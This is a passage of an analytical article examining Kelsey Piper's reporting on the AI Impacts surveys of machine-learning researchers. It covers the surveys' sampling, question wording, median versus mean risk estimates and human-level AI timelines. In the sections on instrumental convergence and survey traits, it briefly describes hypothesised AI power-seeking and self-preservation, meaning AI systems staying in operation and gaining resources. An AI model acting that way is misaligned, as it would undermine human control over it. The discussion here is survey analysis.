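# Kelsey Piper's reporting on surveys of AI researchers about AI risk

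## Who Kelsey Piper is and what the surveys asked

In January 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published an article in Vox titled "Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created, new study finds". The study was a survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 the group has been asking people who publish in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, when machines will be able to do everything human workers do, and how that is likely to turn out for humanity. The result that has drawn most of the attention is that the median researcher gives a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Piper argued that this figure had been too consistent across surveys to be a fluke, and that the survey as a whole showed that researchers in the field are radically unsure where their work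 is heading. How well the results support her depends on who answered and exactly what AI Impacts asked them.

Piper wrote the article for Future Perfect, a section of Vox. According to the introduction to her talk *Future Perfect*, Vox launched the section in 2018 to cover the most critical issues of the day from the standpoint of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. She has since moved to The Argument, a liberal magazine based in Washington. In June 2026, the magazine's staff list, *The Team*, still listed her as a staff writer in Oakland covering AI, technology, science and politics.

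### Who received the surveys

AI Impacts calls its series the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The group contacts people listed as authors at leading publication venues, so "expert" here means someone who recently had a paper accepted at one of those venues. Most machine-learning research is published at conferences, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on two of the biggest, NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) and ICML. For 2023 the group added three more conferences and a journal, JMLR.

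| Survey | Venues sampled | Invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, authors from 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | about 21.5% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, a random half of authors from 2021 | about 4,300 | 738 | about 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, authors from 2022 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |

The number invited in 2022 is an estimate calculated from the response rate. The 15 percent response rate for 2023 counts only email addresses that worked. AI Impacts' web page on that round, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. The rate is just under 14 percent if all 20,066 are counted.

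A "respondent" is anyone who answered at least one question, which makes the 2022 survey look somewhat larger than it was. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that 95 percent of respondents finished in 2023 but only 73 percent, or 536 people, in 2022. The 2023 survey added new venues, but its respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML answered much like the full sample, so comparisons across the years are reasonable.

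### One respondent's path through the 2023 survey

AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 researchers, including some who had papers at ICLR in 2022, and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. The team emailed researchers on October 10, 2023 to tell them a survey was coming. It sent the invitation on October 15 and reminders on October 17, 20, 22 and 23. The survey closed on October 24.

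The invitation gives the topic as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's 2025 defence of the method, explains the vagueness as a guard against non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey think differently from those who do not. If the email had asked about human extinction, researchers who worry about extinction might have been more likely to reply. But the email also names some of the authors and their affiliations and links to the earlier surveys, so recipients who follow the links, or who took part before, can work out roughly what the survey will ask.

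She also gets $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint behind Piper's article, describes a pilot in which the team offered the money to a random 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group.

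Each respondent sees a random selection of questions because the full set is too long for one sitting. Most questions go to between 5 and 50 percent of respondents, so a result from a survey of 2,778 people can be based on 300 answers even if no one skipped the question. Random assignment also lets the team word the same question differently for different people and measure the framing effect, the change in answers that comes from wording alone. Before the survey, AI researchers and students explained in interviews how they understood the new questions.

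Each researcher asked about the timing of human-level AI gets one of two targets that sound nearly the same. The more common one, with 1,714 usable answers, is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, with 774 answers, is "full automation of labor" (FAOL), meaning the point at which machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is inherently an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both also add "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts once machines could do it, even if no employer has bought one.

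However, the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question doesn't, and it follows questions about particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and an occupation the respondent thinks will be among the last to be automated. Respondents are also randomly assigned to give either a year for each of three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) or a probability for each of three dates, and they keep the same format throughout. These differences in framing and format change the forecast years a great deal.

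### The two kinds of risk question

Human extinction first comes up on the third page of the survey. By then, half the respondents have rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, including deepfakes, worsening inequality and a powerful AI system whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe. Up to this point, respondents can click ahead without answering. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything.

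Every respondent had to answer the question on the third page before continuing. It asked them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to say how good or bad its overall effect on humanity will be in the long run, by dividing 100 percent among five categories. The categories were extremely good, with a rapid rise in human flourishing as the example; good overall; roughly neutral; bad overall; and "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

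This is the only one of the risk questions that goes back to 2016, and the 5 percent in Piper's argument about a fluke is the median for its last category, "extremely bad." Extinction is only an example of that category, so a respondent may also include other calamities, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The answers are also conditional on HLMI existing. Someone who gives "extremely bad" 10 percent, but thinks there is only an even chance that HLMI will ever exist, puts the overall chance of disaster from HLMI at 5 percent.

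According to Piper, critics of the 2016 survey prompted the team to ask for more detail in 2022. The team added a separate question about extinction or disempowerment, and our researcher sees one of its three versions near the end of the survey. Each version begins "What probability do you put on", followed by a cause and the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differ as follows.

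| Version | Cause named | Time limit | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none | 149 | 1,321 |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 162 | 661 |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | not asked | 655 |

No version requires respondents to assume that HLMI will arrive, or to weigh the bad outcome against good ones in the same answer, so the two kinds of question overlap but aren't equivalent. Neither kind isolates literal extinction. AI Impacts chose the wider phrase because it cares about any scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, including one in which some people survive with no say over their future. Grace concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability belongs to extinction itself, and that some respondents wrote in comments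 that they had other disasters in mind. A headline that presents the result as "risk of extinction" therefore goes beyond what respondents were asked.

A consistent person would give the general version of the question at least as high a probability as either of the others, because any catastrophe that comes from losing control of AI, or that happens within a century, also counts under the general version. Each respondent saw only one version, so we can't check whether any individual was consistent. We can only compare the answers of separate random groups, which were small in 2022.

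Nearly all respondents answered both kinds of question in 2023. The five-category question received 2,704 usable answers, from 97 percent of respondents, and the three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question received 2,637 in total, from 95 percent. The hundred-year version has only 655 answers because the survey software gave about three quarters of the sample one of the other two versions, not because they declined to answer.

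### What a median of 5 percent means

AI Impacts and Piper both put the risk results mainly as medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order. Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities for an extremely bad outcome:

0, 0, 1, 5, **5**, 5, 10, 20, 50

The fifth answer is the middle one, so the median is 5 percent. This means that at least half the group said 5 percent or more, and at least half said 5 percent or less. Six of the nine said 5 or more and six said 5 or less, because the three who said exactly 5 belong to both counts. Only three said more than 5, so a median of 5 percent doesn't mean that half the group thinks the risk is higher than that. The difference between "5 or more" and "more than 5" would hardly matter if people answered to two decimal places, but people tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability, and many may pick the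 same one.

The mean, or ordinary average, of the nine answers is just under 11 percent, more than twice the median, because the single answer of 50 pulls it up. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. This helps when a few respondents give wild answers, but it also makes the median slow to reflect changes of opinion. If the three most worried researchers in the example came down from 10, 20 and 50 percent to 6, 7 and 8, the mean would fall to about 4 percent and the median would still be 5. The median can therefore stay the same from one survey to the next even when opinion has shifted, which matters for any argument that relies on the same figure recurring.

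### Where the surveys have appeared

The 2016 survey came out in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. Piper's article on the 2023 survey drew on the January 2024 preprint, which had not yet been peer-reviewed. The same journal published the final paper in October 2025, with the 2022 results alongside those of 2023. The medians for the risk questions are the same in the preprint and the final paper.

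AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace's FAQ listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025 and still did in June 2026. Searches in December 2026 found no published results.

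## What the surveys found about extreme risk and how Piper read it

The median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence a 5 percent chance in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median answer to the question about human extinction or disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version. The 2023 figures are still the newest in the series. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* used them as the human benchmark for 241 language models. The models' median answer to the general version of the extinction question was 10 percent.

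All figures in the table are percentages.

| Question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Share giving 10 or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome | 5 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 38 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | not asked | 5 | 5 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 47 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control | not asked | 10 | 10 | 20.5 | 19.4 | 51 |
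| Extinction or disempowerment, hundred-year | not asked | not asked | 5 | not asked | 14.4 | 41 |

### The spread behind the medians

In 2022, respondents' answers varied too widely for a single number to describe them. Forty-eight percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 25 percent gave it no chance. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace 2023) charts every respondent's answer side by side, ordered by the probability they gave the worst category.

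The 2023 answers were somewhat lower. Grace and colleagues report that 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent, and one in ten gave it 25 percent or more. Among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, 56 percent gave it at least 5 percent, close to the figure for all respondents. The share was lower, at 48 percent, among people with twenty or more years in their current field, so their median must be under 5 percent.

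These shares count everyone who said 10 percent *or more*. Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" in one passage, but that can't be right for the loss-of-control version, because if 51 percent of respondents had answered above 10 percent, the median would be above 10 percent.

For the general version in 2023, the mean of 1,321 answers was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median of 5 percent, because answers can go 95 points above the median but only 5 points below it. The median alone doesn't show how worried the upper half was. The lower half can't average more than 5 percent, so the upper half must average at least 27 percent to produce a mean of 16.2.

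### The argument in Piper's article

Piper recalls that the 2016 survey was controversial from the start, because hardly anyone was then discussing catastrophe from powerful AI. She takes up three suspicions that a reasonable sceptic could have had. The people running the survey were themselves worried about extinction and might have biased the results. The most optimistic researchers might not have bothered to reply. And those who did reply might not have thought very hard about the extinction answer. Her argument goes roughly like this:

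1. The 2022 and 2023 surveys found much the same as the 2016 survey, so it is hard to believe that 2016 was a fluke.
2. The answers stayed between 5 and 10 percent however the team asked the question.
3. By 2023 the question had gone mainstream, so few respondents can have been meeting it for the first time.
4. The most reasonable reading is therefore that researchers are "radically unsure" whether powerful AI will be wonderful or catastrophic, and they don't agree on what to do about it either.

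This is a claim about what researchers believe, and Piper doesn't argue that 5 percent is the true risk. She ends by warning readers who look to experts for an answer that the experts disagree. She uses expert opinion more carefully here than in her 2018 Vox explainer, "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity", where she told readers what "most experts in the AI field" think about extinction risk without citing a survey.

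### Does repetition rule out a fluke?

Chance in sampling is very unlikely to explain the similar results across the three surveys. The 2016 survey was small and might have happened to draw an unusually pessimistic group, but the same thing would have had to happen again in 2022 and in 2023, when 2,704 people answered the question.

Repeating the survey doesn't correct an error that all three rounds share. Non-response bias, for instance, could push every round too high by a similar amount, and the rounds would still agree with each other. A flaw in the wording could do the same, since AI Impacts says almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Keeping the questions fixed lets the team measure change over time, but it also repeats any flaws in them. Piper's first two suspicions, about the organisers and about the optimists who didn't respond, both concern errors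 of this kind. Answering them requires evidence about how the team wrote the questions and about the people who didn't reply, which a second and third survey by the same method can't supply.

The surveys also agree less closely than their repeated median of 5 percent suggests. In 2022, 48 percent of the 559 people who answered the five-category question gave the worst category a probability of 10 percent or more. If about a dozen others had done the same, the median would have been 10 percent. A year later, the share had fallen to 38 percent and the mean had fallen from 14 percent to 9. A journalist who had these figures but not the medians could have reported that concern among AI researchers had dropped by a third.

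According to Grace and colleagues, the average probability respondents gave to extremely good outcomes also fell between 2022 and 2023, so respondents moved toward the middle of the scale and not simply toward optimism. The means for the extinction-or-disempowerment question hardly changed, although the 2022 groups, of 149 and 162 people, were too small to show a modest shift. The largest change in the medians came earlier, when the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022. It was still 10 percent in 2023, and the median for an extremely bad outcome did not rise over those years.

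At least a substantial minority of respondents have seen a serious risk in every AI Impacts survey, so "not a fluke" is right in that sense, but it is too strong if it means that opinion has stayed at 5 percent.

### Does the wording matter?

Piper writes that the answers were broadly consistent "no matter how the question was asked", which is true of the medians. But the three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question cover different risks. The general version includes both the risk from loss of control and the risk within a hundred years, so the figures for those two should be no higher than the general figure.

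The answers to the hundred-year version are consistent with the answers to the general version. The median is the same, the mean is slightly lower, and fewer people gave a probability of 10 percent or higher.

The loss-of-control version of the question is narrower than the general version, yet its median answer was twice as high, 10 percent against 5, in both 2022 and 2023. Its mean was also higher in both years. The 2023 gap between the means was 3.2 points, about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a gap that random assignment would produce on its own), so it is unlikely that more worried people saw that version by chance. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes a catastrophe easier to picture and so more believable. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI. Either way, the narrower outcome was rated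 more probable than the broader one that includes it, which shows that many of these numbers are impressions rather than calculations.

A second mismatch is between the general version and the five-category question. In 2023 the mean for the "extremely bad" category was 9 percent, against 16.2 percent for the general version, which was answered by a random subset of the same respondents. The "extremely bad" figure should be the higher one, because the category is broader and the question assumes that HLMI will exist. The general version also covers disasters caused by AI short of HLMI, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The format may matter more. Someone with no idea might write 50 percent next to a question that stands alone, but would be unlikely to put half of the total into one of five categories.

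Grace and colleagues think most of the probability on "extremely bad" might be for extinction or disempowerment, because the two kinds of answer are close. The medians are close but the means aren't, and when people choose from a short list of round numbers, their median answers are often equal even for questions they understand differently. The surveys support a fairly modest part of Piper's claim, which is that the median answer has been from 5 to 10 percent under every wording AI Impacts has tried.

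### Had the respondents thought about it?

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two widely signed open letters warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Piper finds it "hard to imagine" that many researchers in 2023 were still answering a question they had never considered. She is probably right, at least in the sense that few would have been new to the question.

Only 10.3 percent of survey respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6 percent said the same about when such machines might arrive. Most respondents, then, had encountered the subject but had not studied it closely.

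Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher answers. On the extinction-or-disempowerment question, Grace and colleagues found a median of 9 percent among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5 percent among those who had thought "little" or "very little". This partly supports Piper, because the headline result doesn't depend on a small group of enthusiasts if researchers with little interest in the subject still give a median of 5 percent. But it also means that people answer 5 percent when they have barely thought about the matter. They may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", in which case we should expect the same figure in every survey, whatever happens in the field.

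The survey can't show why the figure was higher among those who had thought more about AI risk. Thinking about it may make people more worried, or people who were already worried may spend more time thinking about it.

Another table in the same appendix suggests a far bigger difference, but it isn't safe to rely on. In that table, 71 percent of the people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome *more* than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought less. The next table puts the median for that outcome at 5 percent in both groups. A group can't have a median of 5 percent if 71 percent of its members answered above 10, so at least one of the tables contains a mistake.

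In a separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 21 percent of the AI experts questioned had heard of "instrumental convergence". ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because those means help with almost any goal. Many arguments for extinction-level risk depend on it. The figure is only suggestive of how well AI experts know these arguments, because a researcher can know the idea without knowing the name, and Field's experts were not AI Impacts' respondents.

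AI Impacts did ask its respondents about a version of the idea in 2023. It listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them by 2043. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" least likely, and it was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. It would be a stretch to say that they had weighed the main argument for catastrophe and arrived at 5 percent. Piper's inference holds if "considered" means having heard of the possibility and formed some view of it, but it doesn't show that those views were well informed.

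### How unsure are they?

By "radically unsure," Piper means both that AI researchers disagree with one another and that individual researchers are undecided. The survey supports both claims. Estimates range from zero to 25 percent and beyond, which shows disagreement. Grace and colleagues' best support for her reading is their data on how individuals divided their 100 percent among possible outcomes, which shows indecision. Optimists and pessimists mostly consider the same outcomes possible but give them different probabilities. In 2023, 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

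Still, "some probability" can mean 1 percent. The newsletter version of Piper's article goes too far when it says of a chart of these answers that "Most consider both extremely good outcomes and extremely bad outcomes probable." Most consider both possible, but the median probabilities were only 10 percent for extremely good outcomes and 5 percent for extremely bad ones.

The phrase also leaves out respondents' tilt toward optimism. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, gives means of 23 percent for extremely good outcomes, 29 for good on balance, 21 for neutral, 18 for bad on balance and 9 for extremely bad. That comes to 52 percent for good outcomes and 27 for bad ones. The average respondent is hopeful and takes the chance of disaster seriously, which is a more definite position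 than being torn.

Researchers also tend to doubt that the public is worried for good reasons. Among a random group of 671 survey respondents asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The question covers every sort of AI risk, so the result doesn't contradict the extinction figures, but it fits poorly with the idea that the profession is alarmed.

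Piper adds that researchers seem to disagree even more about what to do than about whether there is a problem. They disagree, for example, about how fast AI should progress. When asked which global rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, about 35 percent of survey respondents chose something slower than the current speed, 27 percent chose the current speed, and 38 percent chose something faster. Only 5 percent chose "much slower", while 16 percent chose "much faster".

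Piper notes that researchers agree much more about safety research. In 2023, 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give it a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. But the survey defined safety research broadly. Its examples included making AI systems easier to interpret and working out policies to spread the benefits of AI, so respondents could want more of it without having extinction in mind.

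Respondents answered more cautiously as the questions got closer to catastrophe. One set of questions described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI system will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. This is easier to explain if many of them believed the danger was still a long way off.

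## When researchers expected human-level AI

Respondents' forecasts for human-level AI depended on which of two questions they were asked. In 2023, those asked when machines would outdo people at every task (HLMI) gave an even chance by 2047, while those asked about every occupation (FAOL) gave an even chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues list the combined forecasts from all three surveys.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
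|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50 percent chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10 percent chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50 percent chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that also gave 2060 for a similar milestone. But in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier.

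The venues added in 2023 don't explain the change, since forecasts from authors at the old and new venues differed by only about three months for HLMI and six years for FAOL. Chance doesn't explain it either, since among respondents who gave years for set probabilities, a drop this large in the HLMI date would be very unlikely if opinion had stayed the same (p = 0.0001). Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less, by an average of one year across the 32 tasks included in both surveys, though most of those tasks were already expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move.

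### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date in four steps.

1. Each respondent supplies three points: either the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent, or the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The team fits a curve to each person's points. The curve starts at zero and climbs toward 100 percent as the years pass. It comes from a standard family, the gamma distributions, and two numbers fix its shape, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly. The software picks the closest fit.
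3. The team averages the curves. For each future year, it adds up everyone's probabilities and divides by the number of people. In symbols, F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n, where F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI arrives within t years.
4. The forecast is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

Suppose there are only two respondents. Ana expects HLMI soon and Ben doesn't. Their curves give these probabilities, in percent:

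| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Average | 25 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 75 |

The forecast is 30 years, because that is when the average reaches 50 percent. Ana reaches 50 percent at 10 years and Ben at 100, so averaging those years would instead give 55. Neither figure describes what either of them believes. At 30 years, Ana is almost sure that HLMI has arrived, while Ben is almost sure that it hasn't.

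Averaging years doesn't work on the real answers, because some respondents wrote "never" and the team recorded that as 100 million years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published, gives a mean answer of about 457,000 years for a 90 percent chance of HLMI. A more practical alternative is to take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. If a third respondent agrees with Ben, the median forecast is Ben's 100 years, while the mean method gives about 70 years.

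In the real data, this choice barely changes the 50 percent dates, but the median gives lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for distant years. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He also tried curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, which made almost no difference to the combined forecast.

He also treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight, a change that matters more for the headline. The pooled forecast, using medians, is a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The same survey can therefore yield 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the date for human-level AI.

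Adamczewski also found that the FAOL respondents fall into two groups. For 2080 and 2100, many of their curves are near zero and many others are near certainty. The 2116 date is much like the 30 years in the example, in that it is where the average of the two groups happens to cross 50 percent.

### Why the two dates are 69 years apart

Full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or very soon after it, because it is hard to see which occupation would be left once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet respondents in all three surveys put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI. The gap also appears in the raw answers, so it isn't a product of the curve-fitting. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of each, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

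Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Based on their experience testing the questions, they suggest in the January 2024 preprint that respondents may include physical work when they imagine automating an occupation but not when they imagine automating a task. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would *adopt* the machines, although they were told not to.

Question order is another possible explanation. FAOL respondents had just answered questions about particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated, and thinking about hard cases may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs. The jobs they expected to be automated last were most often in computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences, so many respondents seem to have picked jobs close to their own.

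The HLMI question's assumption of undisrupted science could also explain the gap if respondents expected a war or another calamity to hold up research. However, among people who gave probabilities for set dates, the median was 50 percent for HLMI within 40 years and 10 percent for FAOL within 50. If the two milestones are the same, the typical respondent would need to put the chance of undisrupted science at 20 percent or less, since 20 percent of 50 percent is 10 percent, and few AI researchers are likely to be that pessimistic.

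Asking for probabilities instead of years also produces later forecasts. In 2023, people who gave probabilities forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 17 years for people who gave years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The format can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, though, because they split respondents to both questions evenly between the two formats.

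The wording and order of the questions are therefore the likelier causes. AI Impacts could separate their effects by asking a random group the FAOL question without the questions about jobs before it. The team also made a rough third estimate by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started in it, then projecting the same pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years estimated for HLMI than to the 93 estimated for FAOL. But human-level performance in many separate areas of AI wouldn't necessarily mean that machines could do everything.

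### What Piper left out

Piper's January 2024 article says that AI Impacts asked researchers about timing, but it gives no forecast years. Her readers therefore didn't learn that researchers had just brought their forecast for human-level AI forward by 13 years, one of the largest changes in the survey's history, or that they gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, four years after the survey. Without those forecasts, the median for an extremely bad outcome, which was 5 percent again, makes researchers' views look more settled than they were.

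They also missed the clearest evidence of how much wording matters. Changing the risk question at most doubled the median, from 5 to 10 percent, while asking about FAOL instead of HLMI nearly quadrupled the predicted wait. The comparison is rough, because a percentage has an upper limit and a number of years doesn't. Still, a reader who knew that the same group of researchers gave answers 69 years apart to nearly the same question would be slower to trust that their answers about extinction were stable.

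The omission is odd because the timing answers are some of the best support for Piper's conclusion that researchers are deeply unsure. When Adamczewski pooled the two questions, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1 to 60 percent. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. Of those asked, 44 percent said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

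Quoting 2047 alone would have left out the later FAOL date. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six of the seven gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the FAOL date. Grace (2022) had herself warned in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022* that the HLMI headline "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

### The task forecasts against events

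Researchers in the 2023 survey also predicted when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. By December 2026, some of the tasks with the longest forecasts had already become feasible.

Respondents expected AI to have an even chance of solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input in 27 years, by about 2050. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026, about 24 years before that date. In the same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settles how fast large matrices can be multiplied, another question that had been open for decades, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

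Researchers forecast that it would take 22 years, until about 2045, for AI to routinely come up with and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. AI can clearly do the proving now. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Its three human authors credit the main ideas entirely to AI. But the problem was decades old, so the AI didn't have to come up with the question.

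Respondents estimated that it would take 19 years, until about 2042, for AI to be able to turn a one-sentence research question into a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference. This milestone is still in doubt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results.

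Respondents also got the order wrong. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports that they expected AI to write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list in about seven years. That was some twenty years before they expected it to solve a famous mathematical problem. It is hard to say whether AI can write such a book yet, but it solved such a problem sooner than they expected.

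These results don't prove that the forecasts were too late in general. A 50 percent date allows for an early arrival, and in 2026 the only error that can be visible in a forecast for the 2040s is that it was too late. Errors in the other direction will take decades to appear. Some older forecasts for physical work already look less cautious. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of outperforming human truck drivers by 2027. In November 2026 Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States after several of its cars entered a construction closure, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo's vehicles are cars, but long-distance trucks do most of their driving on freeways.

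### Expert timelines in 2026

Newer forecasts vary widely depending on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a mostly junior group who used the HLMI definition. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040.

A more senior panel gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for "artificial general intelligence", with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

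The institute's milestone differs from HLMI, so this result doesn't show that expert opinion has stayed the same since 2023. The institute's definition covers only non-physical work. The AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every such occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as the human. HLMI also covers physical work and has to be cheaper than people. In scope and cost, the institute's milestone is therefore easier to reach. However, it also requires a product on the market, while HLMI only has to be feasible.

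The 2050 date also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the date for an even chance would be roughly 2057, when the experts' curve reaches 62.5 percent, because 80 percent of 62.5 is 50.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical proofs. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. AI had almost reached that level by May 8, when the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

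## Objections to the surveys' methods and the replies

Piper herself noted that the organisers have their own fears about AI, that optimists might not have replied, and that some answers might have been hasty. Critics have raised other objections that she left out, saying that the questions assume too much and explain too little, that people are bad at expressing very small probabilities, that "extinction or disempowerment" mixes two outcomes, and that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters. Several of these critics appear in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which is about the same preprint that Piper covered.

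### The people who didn't reply

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, received an invitation to the AI Impacts survey in 2023 and ignored it, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract people who get less email or strongly want to be heard, and so more junior people. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics.

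She is right about the conferences, so the results describe authors at six venues, not everyone who studies AI. Her guess about junior people matters less because the most highly cited respondents answered much like the rest, though those with twenty or more years in their field were somewhat less worried.

The bigger problem is nonresponse. Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey responded. Of those who responded, 57.8 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, so 8.7 percent of the researchers invited are known to hold that view. The evidence that the median answer represents the views of the other 85 percent is indirect.

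It wouldn't take much bias to move the median. If *q* is the percentage of non-respondents who would have said 5 percent or more, the percentage among everyone invited is

0.15 × 57.8 + 0.85 × *q*

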